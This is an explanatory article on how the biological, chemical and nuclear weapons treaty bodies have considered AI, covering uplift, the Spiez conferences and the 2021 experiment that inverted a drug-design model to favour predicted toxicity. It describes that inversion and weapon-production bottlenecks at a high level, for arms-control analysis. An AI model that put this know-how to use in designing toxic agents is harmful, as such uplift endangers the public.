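# Artificial intelligence in the biological, chemical and nuclear weapons treaty bodies

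## The treaties, their scientific advisers and what AI help with weapons means

Three treaties contain most of the international law on weapons of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 each ban a whole class of weapon. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, leaves five states with nuclear arms and forbids its other members to acquire them. The treaties' member governments meet in Geneva, The Hague, Vienna and New York to review how the rules are working, and in recent years they have begun to ask whether artificial intelligence makes the weapons easier to get. How much they can do about it depends on each treaty's institutions and procedures, which differ greatly and were designed long before large language models existed.

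### The biological treaty

The BWC took effect in 1975 and was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. Its parties, 189 of them by September 2025, agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons, or to help anyone else get them. They did not create an organisation to make sure they comply. The treaty's only permanent staff work in the Implementation Support Unit, part of the UN's disarmament branch in Geneva. Governments agreed in 2022 to enlarge the unit from three people to four, according to its background paper for a UN conference, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025).

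Governments review the treaty at a conference about every five years, most recently in late 2022 and next in 2027. Between conferences they hold a three-day annual meeting. Since 2023 a Working Group has also had up to 15 days a year to propose ways of strengthening the treaty, including measures on science and verification. The Working Group adopts its report by consensus, so any delegation can block it. Its next session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

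The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may hold a veto. Beyond that, the treaty relies on annual forms in which parties describe their laboratories, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. The most parties to submit a form in any year is 113. Talks on a binding verification protocol began in the 1990s and broke down in 2001. Richard Guthrie, in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), concedes these gaps but points out that biological weapons never spread in the way many commentators had feared, and gives the BWC a major part of the credit. He may well be right, though without inspectors the parties have no good way of knowing who runs a secret programme.

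The Biological Weapons Convention has no scientific advisory board. The treaty's 2022 review conference asked the Working Group to recommend a science advisory mechanism, and in August 2026 delegations were still arguing about how often it would report.

### The chemical treaty

The CWC created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which opened in The Hague when the treaty took effect in 1997 and now has 193 member states. Members declare their stockpiles and the factories that handle chemicals of concern, and inspectors visit the sites to check. The OPCW (2025) reported in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* that by August 2025 possessor states had destroyed all 72,304 tons of the chemical weapons they had declared, and inspectors had made 4,891 visits to industrial sites in more than 80 countries.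 Any party may also demand a short-notice inspection of any other, though no government ever has. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can block such an inspection.

Inspectors are much better at checking declarations than at finding what has not been declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of everything it had declared. Yet the OPCW documented many chemical attacks in the country after it joined, and attributed some of them to the Syrian armed forces. The same weakness applies to a small group working in a rented room, which would not declare anything.

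The OPCW has a budget of about €82.9 million for 2026 and approval for 210 industry inspections that year (OPCW, 2025). Its main decision-making body, the Conference of the States Parties, meets for a week each year and holds a special review session every five years. Members seek consensus on matters of substance, but if a further 24 hours of talks do not produce it, a two-thirds majority can decide, according to the OPCW's own account of its procedure. The BWC Working Group cannot fall back on a majority vote when consensus fails.

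The OPCW's Director-General has a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for at most two three-year terms, as the OPCW explains in *Scientific Advisory Board*. They report to the Director-General, who sends their reports to the Executive Council with his own response. They also write a longer survey of new science for every review conference, and they can set up temporary working groups of specialists on one subject, as they did for AI in 2025. The board gives advice but cannot add a chemical to the treaty's lists or order an inspection.

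### The nuclear treaty and the IAEA

NPT parties hold a review conference about every five years and by custom try to adopt its outcome by consensus. The treaty has no secretariat. Under Article III, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks compliance. The agency is older than the treaty and has a far larger staff than the other two bodies. It has 2,500 employees and 180 member states, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*. A General Conference of all members meets every year and a Board of 35 governors meets several times in between. Both can make decisions by vote. In June 2026 the European Union told the Board that it was deeply concerned to hear that the IAEA could pay for operations only until mid-August (European External Action Service, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026).

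The IAEA uses safeguards, a system of accounting, inspection and analysis, to judge whether nuclear material is still in peaceful use. In 2024 it applied them in 190 states. Of these, 182 had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the type that the NPT requires of members without nuclear weapons, and 137 of the 182 also had an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), a reprint of the agency's own release, reports that in 75 of those 137 states the agency concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful activities, while in 61 it could conclude this only for the material that the state had declared. In the five nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA covers selected facilities under voluntary agreements. Some states with very little nuclear material still have an old form of agreement that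 suspends the agency's right to verify anything there, and the IAEA complains about this limitation.

All of these conclusions concern material. *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (IAEA, 2025) similarly describes the agency's role under the regional nuclear-weapon-free zones as verifying that members use nuclear energy solely for peaceful purposes. The agency's accusations also concern material. In 2025 it concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and related activities at three sites, and that it could not determine whether the material was still outside safeguards.

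This makes sense because nobody can build a nuclear explosive without fissile material, which takes large plants to make and which inspectors can weigh, seal and sample. A design program or an AI model needs no such plant and leaves no residue for inspectors to swab, and a safeguards agreement gives the IAEA no general right to ask who is running one. The additional protocol does oblige states to describe some fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, but knowledge on its own is mostly outside the agency's remit. The IAEA also works on nuclear security, the protection of material and sites against theft and sabotage, but it mainly offers guidance and help because states keep responsibility for that protection. The Director General's standing groups of outside advisers, including one on safeguards, advise on the agency's own work.

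The three treaties also differ in what they require of a review. Article XII of the BWC obliges the parties to take account of new scientific and technological developments. Article VIII of the CWC contains nearly the same instruction. The CWC also provides for the advisory board and makes the Director-General responsible for organising it, as The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC* explains. The review clause of the NPT does not mention science. A delegate who wants to raise AI can therefore cite a treaty article at a BWC or CWC review conference, but needs another basis at an NPT one.

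### Why the weapon is illegal and the model is not

The negotiators of the BWC and the CWC knew that a list of banned substances would go out of date, so they defined the weapons by their purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Under the CWC, toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and even then the types and quantities must fit the permitted purpose. The definition covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". The CWC also has three schedules of chemicals, which determine what states must declare and where inspectors go. A poison not listed in them is still a chemical weapon if someone intends to use it as one. Article I of the BWC applies the same test to microbes, other biological agents and toxins.

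The Chemical Weapons Convention covers, without amendment, even a toxic molecule that nobody had described until a computer proposed it. A state that makes the molecule to kill soldiers has made a chemical weapon, but a drug company can make a small sample to test as a painkiller without breaking any rule.

The AI model that proposed the molecule falls outside the definition. It is not a chemical or a munition, and the CWC's remaining category, equipment, covers only items "specifically designed for use directly in connection with" using such munitions. But the treaties also apply to conduct, so a government that trained a model to invent poisons for war would be developing chemical weapons. Article I of the CWC, as reproduced by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, also forbids a party to assist, encourage or induce anyone to do anything the treaty bans. A company that sells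 a general-purpose model with no hostile aim breaches neither convention, even if a customer later misuses it. No treaty body licenses such models, tests them or has a right to examine them.

Both conventions bind governments, and each government has to write the ban into its own criminal law, which many have not finished doing. Among 24 states in the Middle East and nearby, the OPCW counted 14 with comprehensive legislation on the CWC, five with partial legislation and five with none, including two that have not joined the treaty.

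UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, fills part of this gap. It obliges every UN member, whichever treaties it has joined, to deny support to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw their attempts, and to control related materials at home and at the border. "Related materials" include technology if a treaty, an export-control arrangement or a national control list covers it. A government that put an AI model on its control list could argue that the resolution requires it to guard the model. This is only one possible reading, because the resolution does not mention AI. The Council committee that monitors its implementation has no inspectors.

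### Uplift

Whether the gap matters depends on how much AI helps someone who wants a weapon. The usual term is uplift, which means the extra ability to make or use a weapon that a person gains from AI, beyond what they could do with other resources such as the internet. A chatbot that repeats a page from a public textbook provides almost no uplift, though its answer may alarm readers.

Uplift can be measured as the difference between success rates with and without AI, or as their ratio. Suppose researchers give 200 people with no laboratory training a harmless task that stands in for one step of weapon-making. Of the 100 who have only the internet, 4 succeed, compared with 10 of the 100 who also have an AI model. The absolute uplift is 10% − 4% = 6 percentage points, and the ratio is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. If 60% of trained biologists succeed without AI and 66% succeed with it, the absolute uplift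 is again 6 points, but the ratio is only 1.1.

The expected number of additional successes is the absolute difference in success rates multiplied by the number of people trying. A difference of six percentage points means 60 more successes among 1,000 novices and about one more among 20 experts. A ratio alone can mislead badly. A rise from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000 is a fivefold uplift, but among 1,000 people it adds only 0.04 expected successes.

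Novices are a concern mainly because people without training vastly outnumber people with it. The concern about experts is severity, since someone who could already produce a known agent might use AI to attempt a worse one. A success rate on a fixed task would not show this change.

Novices and experts also tend to benefit from different kinds of AI. A language model answers questions in ordinary language, and can give beginners help they lack by explaining a method or suggesting why an experiment failed. Biological and chemical design tools are specialised models that predict or propose molecules, proteins or genomes, and their output is of little use to someone who cannot judge, make and test it. Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, the Brazilian diplomat who chairs the BWC Working Group, raised the design concern when he opened its August 2026 session. CBW Events recorded that he pointed to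 reports of AI-designed viruses not previously seen in nature. The distinction between the two kinds of AI is already weakening, because a language model that can operate other software can run a design tool for someone who could not run it themselves.

### From an idea to a weapon

Building and using a weapon takes more than completing one task. Someone has to form a workable plan, obtain materials and equipment, produce enough of the agent at sufficient quality, keep it usable and deliver it, without poisoning themselves or attracting police attention.

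Suppose, again with invented figures, that a group of novices has an 80% chance of making a sound plan, 20% of getting the materials, 10% of producing the agent and 25% of delivering it, with each figure assuming that the earlier stages succeeded. Their overall chance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 4 in 1,000. An AI model that made their planning perfect would raise this to 5 in 1,000, while one that raised the production figure from 10% to 30% would raise it to 12 in 1,000. A model's high scores on planning questions are therefore little guide to how much it adds to the risk unless we also know which stage was holding people back.

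In biology and chemistry that stage is often production, in large part because of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and can't fully get from written instructions. A baker can tell when dough is ready but would struggle to write down how. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s. It killed people with a nerve agent, most notoriously on the Tokyo underground in 1995, but its attempted biological attacks caused no known deaths.

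Access to materials is a bigger barrier for some of these weapons than for others. Fissile material is the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon, and advice from an AI model does not supply any. The CWC's declarations and trade rules make the chemicals most useful for weapons somewhat harder to get. The barrier is weakest for biological weapons because organisms multiply, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit calls these weapons relatively easy to develop, transfer and conceal compared with other weapons of mass destruction. Aum's failures are hard to reconcile with that description, though perhaps work that is easy for a state laboratory is hard for a sect.

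The main disagreement is over how far AI can substitute for tacit knowledge. Sceptics argue that talking to a model cannot replace years of laboratory work. Others respond that models can supply some of the missing experience, for example when they analyse a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what to change, and that contract laboratories and robots can supply more. Researchers have been trying to test which view is right since 2023.

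## 2012–2020: chemistry and biology merge, and AI is first mentioned

The scientists who advise the treaty bodies came to AI through an older worry, which they called the convergence of chemistry and biology. Chemists were learning to make things that only living organisms used to make, and biologists were learning to use organisms to produce chemicals. This troubled the advisers because separate treaties cover chemical and biological weapons. Computing was at first a small part of the subject, and AI then appeared within it, listed alongside nanotechnology, 3D printing and drones.

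### Between two treaties

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) described how chemistry and biology were merging in its *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2012), a survey for the 2013 review conference. Companies were using enzymes and modified microbes to make ordinary industrial chemicals, some in quantities of more than 45,000 tonnes a year. Laboratories were using chemistry to assemble genes, a few small viruses and one simple bacterial genome.

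Toxins, which are poisons made by living things, and bioregulators, which are chemicals such as hormones that control how a body works, lie between chemistry and biology. Both treaties forbid their use as weapons, yet the board warned that some of them risked falling between the two. The gap was in verification, because the CWC's schedules contained two toxins and no bioregulators, and the BWC has no inspectors. A state that made a bioregulator for a weapon would break both treaties, but routine inspections would not look for it.

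The Royal Society's *The Chemical Weapons Convention and convergent trends* (2013), a seminar report from Britain's academy of sciences, notes that contagiousness and an incubation period set most biological weapons clearly apart from chemical ones, but that toxins and bioregulators blur the distinction. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2018), a network of European research institutes, describes a seminar for the French defence ministry at which participants agreed that the chemical weapons ban had to take account of the convergence of chemistry and biology.

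The SAB did not think that biology would help anyone make the classic nerve and blister agents. Its more immediate concern was which factories should report to the OPCW. Plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals must declare themselves if they produce them "by synthesis". Governments disagreed over whether fermentation counts, so some declared such plants and others did not. The board had advised in 1999 that biological processes should count, and it repeated this advice in 2012 and 2018. Since clear advice had not settled the question in 19 years, we should not expect too much from the board's later and much vaguer recommendations on AI.

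To study convergence, the board convened a temporary working group of chemists and biologists, which met four times between November 2011 and November 2013. In *On the Convergence of Chemistry and Biology*, Mogl (2013) described the group to BWC delegates at a lunchtime event in Geneva in August 2013. The group had 13 members and invited guest speakers, and William Kane chaired all but its first meeting. Its final report, the OPCW's *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014), warned that new production processes, combined with advances in drug discovery and delivery, could help someone develop new toxic chemicals as weapons. The OPCW's Director-General told the Executive Council that he agreed with the group's recommendations.

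### Why Switzerland started the Spiez conferences

Stefan Mogl, who gave that lunchtime talk, was head of chemistry at Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to the laboratory's *NBC arms control*, its staff also advise Swiss delegations and run the office that receives the Swiss chemical industry's declarations under the CWC. Mogl also chaired the SAB, and in that role he introduced the 2012 survey to the governments reviewing the treaty (Mogl 2013, *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology*).

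That survey included a request for more contact between experts on the two treaties, and for technical reviews in other settings to support the discussion, but nobody had a standing duty to provide either. In 2014, the year the OPCW's working group finished, Switzerland held the first Spiez CONVERGENCE conference. It looks very much like an answer to the board's request, although the Swiss give a broader purpose. Spiez Laboratory's *Spiez CONVERGENCE* (2026) describes a platform for discussing how merging disciplines may affect both conventions and export controls, including the technology for producing toxic chemicals, toxins and microorganisms.

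The conference meets roughly every two years and brings together people from research, industry and politics (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, *Chemical weapons*). Scientists present work from their own field, and all the participants then discuss how it could be used for hostile purposes. At the second conference, the session chairs included a British Foreign Office official and an independent consultant on chemical and biological arms control, and the note-takers came from a foundation and two research centres (Schmidt and Mogl, 2016, *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2016*). The Swiss foreign and defence departments and a security studies centre at the technical university in Zurich supported the meeting.

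Spiez Laboratory writes the report of each conference and takes responsibility for the content, which is not an official Swiss position. This probably allows franker discussion than a treaty meeting does, because nobody has to negotiate the text or defend it at home, but it also means that no government is bound to act on the report.

The organisers also revisit subjects. Mogl and Schmidt (2018), in *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2018*, argued that returning to a technology after two years shows how fast it is moving, how mature it is and whether it matters to the treaties, which improves predictions. Scientists are meant to benefit too. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), a group that includes several of the organisers, argued in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* that everyone involved in research must think about its unexpected risks, and that the strength of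 the two bans depends partly on scientists helping policy makers to judge those risks.

The results reached both treaties through briefings and personal contacts. A programme from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a two-hour Swiss briefing for BWC delegates in December 2014 on the first conference. SAB members went to Spiez in 2014 and 2016, and the OPCW put the conference on the agenda of the board's October 2016 session. The following month, the OPCW (2016) gave diplomats a reading list that included the second Spiez report and the board's own workshop reports.

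### Computing at Spiez before 2021

In 2016 the subjects were gene editing, 3D printing, making large biological molecules, using DNA to store data and build tiny structures, and "omics", the study of all of an organism's genes or proteins at once. AI was not a separate subject. Big data was covered under omics, where Schmidt and Mogl noted that biologists were moving from reading genetic data to understanding it and that the reliability of the data was an issue.

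The participants also discussed tacit knowledge. They concluded that it is needed to make something that "actually works", and that lacking it hinders groups without state backing but does not stop them from making crude weapons. The organisers advised policy makers to beware of hype and keep their responses proportionate.

Two years later AI had its own slide, in the part of the programme on bioinformatics, omics and big data. Mogl and Schmidt reported that machine learning with neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) had become better at prediction when it had plenty of data and computing power. It could predict how well a reaction would perform, suggest structures with improved properties and widen the range of materials that chemists could make. The slide ends with the sentence "Reliable safeguards need to be found and implemented".

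This may have been an early warning about AI-designed weapons, but Mogl and Schmidt did not specify what the safeguards were for. The slides just before it deal with the privacy of patients' genetic data, so the safeguards could equally have been meant to prevent leaks of medical records.

Mogl and Schmidt were more specific about automation. They asked whether someone could use a cloud laboratory for malevolent purposes, or attack one remotely. These robotic facilities carry out experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. They also described an automated synthesiser that could make several small molecules on the same hardware and that an operator could control from anywhere. They observed that the conference's discussions had moved since 2014 away from materials and equipment and towards information, automation and remote manufacturing.

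This is a problem for treaties that rely on declaring and inspecting physical things. If the scientist is in one country and the robot in another, with only a file passing between them, checks on equipment shipments will miss the transfer. Mogl and Schmidt expected controls on data and other intangible transfers to matter more, and asked whether the existing systems for implementing the treaties would still work. They expected less change in what small groups could do. These groups would remain opportunistic, limited by materials, equipment, cost, tacit knowledge and the difficulty of spreading an agent. At the next conference, in 2021, a drug-discovery company reported that its software could design toxic molecules.

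### What the OPCW's advisers made of AI

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of the OPCW's 2025 working group on AI, dates the OPCW's interest in AI to a remark in the SAB's 2012 survey about growing databases of chemicals and the global sharing of data. This is a generous reading, because the survey's passages on databases are about screening compounds for use as drugs and do not mention AI. They do, however, contain the board's first argument about whether computers make new poisons easier to find.

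By 2012 drug researchers had screened millions of compounds, and some people feared that the results included prototypes for new weapons. The board accepted that such techniques could be used to find toxic chemicals, but judged that the huge databases posed no greater risk to the treaty than the much smaller ones that existed before the treaty.

The board reasoned that nearly all the new data came from test-tube experiments. A compound that disturbs an enzyme in a dish may do little to a living person. Researchers in the 1950s to 1970s screened only thousands of compounds, but they tested a large share of them on animals, which is a far better way to measure toxicity. The board added that every nerve agent on the schedules could be traced to pesticide research of the 1930s to 1970s, and that turning a new toxic compound into a weapon would take "a major (and covert) offensive programme".

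This was a sensible judgement about the databases of 2012. But its first half assumes that computers cannot predict what a molecule does to a living body, and the judgement would be much less reassuring if a program learned to do so from the old animal data. The board was already describing "virtual" screening, in which a computer fits imaginary molecules to a model of their biological target. Some of the software was free and ran on a desktop computer. The second half has held up better, because a predicted molecule still has to be made, stored and delivered.

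At the 2013 review conference, governments held a plenary session on science that the CWC Review Conference Report's *Completion of the thematic review and discussion of science and technology* (2013) calls novel. Over the next few years, the SAB began to discuss computing regularly. In October 2016 it discussed computational chemistry as a tool for studying chemical warfare agents.

Participants discussed applications of AI at a July 2017 workshop in Rio de Janeiro, "Innovative Technologies for Chemical Security", which looked at how new technology could help the OPCW do its job. The SAB held the workshop with the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, the US National Academies and two Brazilian scientific societies, and the European Union funded it. The OPCW's agenda for the board's meeting that October listed computer-aided engineering tools under chemical forensics and investigative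 technologies. At this stage the advisers were mainly interested in how AI and other computing tools could help inspectors.

The SAB's next five-yearly survey, the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018), has the same emphasis. The board drew on 27 meetings and 453 presentations and briefings since 2013, and AI was a very small part of what it heard. The summary lists AI with remote sensing, data mining, forensic science and automated systems as something that can "increase the OPCW's capability to verify compliance".

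In an annex section on "Big Data, informatics and artificial intelligence", the board imagined sensors and automated systems that would detect an unusual chemical change in the environment as it happened, and data analysis that could follow chemicals through supply chains. It warned that poor data would give unverifiable results, and it raised questions about cyber security, the law and how to validate the information. These problems all concern whether the OPCW could trust such a tool, and none involves someone using it to poison people. On AI itself, the board began by observing that the tools were becoming more accessible.

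The SAB recommended that it and the OPCW's staff "should continue to assess developments" in technical fields that included computational chemistry, big data, informatics, AI, forensic science, remote sensing and unmanned systems. The recommendation included no deadline and mentioned no risks. The board was more specific about misuse elsewhere in the same survey, where it recommended monitoring drones in case someone develops them to deliver chemical weapons.

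Two of the board's general views help to explain why it was so relaxed. It held that the treaty's general purpose criterion already covers any new chemical, however many the literature reports. It was also suspicious of what it called "scientific fashions", and preferred to ask what a technology could do in the field. Both are good principles, but the first only determines whether a new poison would be illegal, not whether it would be easier to find.

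Governments heard about the survey more than once. *Developments in Science and Technology* (Timperley, Tang and Forman, 2018) presented the board's work in June to the group preparing the review conference. At the conference in November, Mogl and Schmidt gave diplomats their talk on Spiez, including the slide on AI. The conference ended without an agreed final document, so the recommendation on AI remained advice from the board.

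### Gene editing takes the floor in Geneva

The BWC had no board to write such a survey. Its Meeting of States Parties agreed instead, in December 2017, to hold expert meetings every summer from 2018 to 2020, with science and technology as one of five subjects. The governments chose genome editing as the special scientific topic for 2018. *Chemical and biological security threats*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also covers another of the five subjects, cooperation and assistance between members.

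The first round, in August 2018, lasted eight days, two of them on science and technology. UN News reported that delegates from more than 100 states discussed CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, and the growth of "DIY biological labs" outside universities and companies. CRISPR presented almost the same dilemma that governments would later face with AI. Daniel Feakes, who headed the treaty's small support unit, thought it could potentially help someone develop more effective biological weapons, but said a ban was out of the question because it could do so much good. He said states needed to manage the technique so that people used it responsibly.

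AI does not appear in the UN News account. This is decent evidence that delegates' attention was mostly elsewhere, but AI may still have come up, because a short news story would leave out a passing remark or a single working paper.

No agreed text on AI followed, and the procedure made one unlikely. The experts could only discuss the issues, and any conclusions required consensus at the governments' meeting each December. In 2018 and 2019 the governments reached no consensus on any outcome from the expert meetings, including on gene editing. The pandemic then delayed the 2020 meetings until 2021.

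## 2021–2022: the Spiez conference and the toxic-molecule experiment

The fourth Spiez CONVERGENCE conference met in September 2021, three years after the third instead of the usual two. The Swiss organisers had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that uses AI to look for treatments for rare and neglected diseases, to speak about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. Sean Ekins, who runs the company, and his colleague Fabio Urbina decided to try such misuse on a computer before the talk. Their result is probably still the best-known example of AI and chemical weapons, though people often overstate what the team found.

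The two men later wrote that the possibility of misuse had never occurred to them. They worked with data and software, and had thought of dangerous research as something other people did in laboratories with pathogens or poisons. The organisers were used to scientists who had not considered misuse. Brackmann and colleagues recall that the question "What harm could your research do?" made many participants rethink their work, and they conclude that scientists' intentions are often less of a problem than their being unaware that their work could be misused.

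### What the computer did

Chemists can search for drugs by computer in two ways. They can have a program pick out promising molecules from a large existing library, or they can use a generator, which proposes new ones. After each round of proposals, a second program predicts the molecules' properties and scores them, and the generator adjusts its next proposals towards those that scored well. Normally, a molecule gains points for a predicted useful effect on the body and loses points for predicted toxicity.

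The team changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity too. It also steered the generator towards molecules resembling one well-known nerve agent, because there are far too many possible molecules to search without direction.

In less than six hours on the company's own server, the generator produced about 40,000 molecules that scored above the team's threshold. They included that nerve agent and several other known warfare agents, none of which had been in the training data. Thousands of others looked similar to known agents, and the program predicted that many of them would be more poisonous.

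One of the models was trained on data from animal tests. In 2012, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had taken reassurance from the limits of test-tube data. The use of animal data weakened that reassurance, but not the board's point about the effort needed to turn a poison into a weapon.

### What nobody did

Nobody made any of the 40,000 molecules or tested any of them for toxicity, even in a dish. The team did not check whether a chemist could make them. In a March 2022 blog post, *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, the company called the work "incredibly preliminary" and said it had stopped when known agents reappeared, which it took as validation.

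This is reasonable but limited validation. The program proposed real nerve agents that were not in its training data, so it had learned something true about what makes molecules poisonous. But the team had directed it towards similar molecules, which makes the result less impressive than finding the agents in an open search would have been. We can also learn very little from it about whether the program could find a new kind of poison.

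The experiment did not measure uplift either. That would have required a comparison, for instance with chemists asked to list known agents and sketch plausible variants using a library but no AI. The people who ran the experiment were also specialists who had spent years building models of this sort. Their generator was a chemical design tool, so the result has no direct bearing on what a chatbot can do for a novice.

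### From a talk to a headline

After the conference, Ekins and Urbina wrote up the work with two arms control specialists, Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological threats at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. *Science* rejected the article. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in March 2022, after several rounds of review in which the editors and referees asked the team to remove much of the technical detail. According to the company, the journal mistakenly put it online too early, so the team first learned of its publication from other people's blogs. Some readers then emailed to ask for the molecules, and the company refused.

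Journalists covered the article widely. The company attributed this partly to timing, since Russia had just launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and people were worried about chemical attacks.

People soon began stating the predictions as facts. *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022), a Lawfare podcast from August 2022, describes in its introduction a model that could design thousands of new weapons "equally as toxic as, if not more toxic than" a named nerve agent. The description omits the word "predicted", and nobody knows whether any new molecule on the list is that toxic.

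A policy paper from the Future of Life Institute (2024), a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, goes further. It describes the output as thousands of "novel chemical weapons", most of which were so new that neither they nor their key precursors (the ingredients used to make them) were on any government watch-list. The claim about precursors cannot come from the experiment, because the team had not worked out how to make any of the molecules and so could not have known what the ingredients were.

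It is also doubtful that thousands of these molecules would slip through a gap in the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security*, a talk for an American government seminar, Ekins (2024) notes that the compounds he displayed all fall under the Convention's schedules. The schedules can cover even a molecule that nobody has named before, because some entries include whole chemical families. This would not stop a criminal, who would not declare the compounds. The Convention's general purpose criterion would cover any molecules outside the schedules.

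### The case against worrying

The critics mostly accepted that the experiment was easy to do. In the blog post *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called it "trivial genius", since anyone who designs drugs by computer knows that a program built to avoid toxicity can be reversed to select for it. He disputed that this brings anybody closer to a weapon.

He started with the predictions, which programs like these infer from a molecule's structure and from compounds that people have already tested. This gives a narrow view of what the molecule will do in a body. Drug companies regularly see compounds that looked excellent on the screen and in the test tube fail in patients. An opinion column in The Japan Times (2022) made the same point that April: computers can propose endless new molecules, but finding out how they behave inside a person "still takes good old-fashioned trial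 and error".

Predictions are also least reliable for the molecules a weapon designer would most want them for. A model is fairly reliable for molecules like those it was trained on and much less so for unfamiliar ones. Connor Coley, a chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised this at an OPCW workshop in June 2022, which *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chemistry* (Saeed, Hotchkiss and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. He advised his audience always to ask which molecules a model is good for, how uncertain its predictions are and whether its training has biased it. He called the concern about misuse obvious but said it "should not be overblown".

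It is also unclear why an attacker would want a new agent. The known ones are already lethal enough for any purpose an attacker might have, and von Csefalvay argued that it is also easier to deny responsibility for using a familiar one. Existing nerve agent antidotes counteract a mechanism shared by the whole class, so he expected them to work just as well against a new nerve agent. He acknowledged that an undetectable agent, or one that could be made without controlled ingredients, would interest people who intended harm, but said that the models of 2022 did not help to find one.

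On this view, the hardest part comes after the design. Someone has to make the substance in quantity and keep it stable until it is needed, and it has to behave usefully when released. Toxicity is only one of the properties that matter, and a military designer might well prefer a less lethal agent that is easier to handle. In "No chemical killer AI (yet)", also published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Marc-Michael Blum argued that ways of making the traditional agents are known and partly published, so using them is easier than working out how to make something new. The Spiez organisers repeated his argument in their account of the conference, even though one of them, Invernizzi, was one of the four who had published the experiment.

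Software that plans how to make a molecule did not close this gap in 2022. Coley said it works well for compounds that resemble ordinary medicines but has trouble with nerve agents, which are small and chemically unusual. Even a good plan leaves out much of what a chemist needs to know, such as the order and speed of mixing or how to isolate the product after each step, and a good deal of this knowledge is tacit.

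### How many of the 40,000 would work?

Invented figures can illustrate the point about unreliable predictions. Suppose a generator proposes 100,000 molecules, 1% of them are toxic enough to matter, and the model correctly classifies 90% of the toxic molecules and 90% of the harmless ones.

There are then 1,000 toxic molecules, and the model correctly flags 900 of them. There are also 99,000 harmless ones, and the model wrongly flags 10% of those, or 9,900. It has flagged 10,800 altogether, of which 900 are truly toxic:

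900 ÷ 10,800 ≈ 8.3%

Although the model is right nine times out of ten, about eleven of every twelve molecules it lists as poisons would be harmless. Harmless molecules are so much more common than toxic ones that the false alarms far outnumber the correct identifications.

If the model's accuracy fell to 70% on unfamiliar molecules, it would flag 700 toxic molecules and 29,700 harmless ones, so only 2.3% of the flagged molecules would be toxic. A generator adds another problem because it searches for molecules with high scores. It will find some that are poisonous and others whose toxicity the model overestimates, and it cannot distinguish between them.

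This supports the critics, though perhaps less than they might like. A chemist who picked molecules at random from the original 100,000 would need to make about 100 to expect one success. Picking from the flagged list at 90% accuracy, the same chemist would need to make about 12. That would save a state with a secret laboratory considerable work, but it would not help someone who cannot make even one of the molecules safely.

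The real proportion for the 2021 experiment could be higher or lower than either figure, but it was not zero, because the list included known agents. Measuring it would require making and testing the molecules, which no responsible person would do.

### The team's answer

Ekins's company did not really dispute the chemistry. In its post, it agreed that the work was limited and was meant to illustrate a talk. It wanted other companies to notice that good data, free software and cheap computing were now available together. Drug companies also face commercial pressure to make and test the molecules their programs propose, to show that AI works. A firm with no one to challenge its work might continue past the point where Ekins and Urbina stopped.

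The company also saw a possible benefit. If a program can identify what makes a compound poisonous, chemists might use it to remove a promising drug's toxicity while keeping its therapeutic effect.

Other speakers at the OPCW's workshop made clear that some of the critics' points will also weaken with time. Marwin Segler of Microsoft said that programs still predicted reaction conditions, experimental success and scaling up poorly. But he expected algorithms to get better within five to ten years at extrapolating beyond their data, and predictions about new poisons are so poor because algorithms do this badly. Richard Bourne of the University of Leeds described a reactor that ran 46 experiments in 37 hours and automatically found the most efficient conditions for a reaction. He asked whether someone could use an automated cycle of designing, making and testing for chemical weapons research,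 but also thought such systems might help to destroy chemical weapons more safely.

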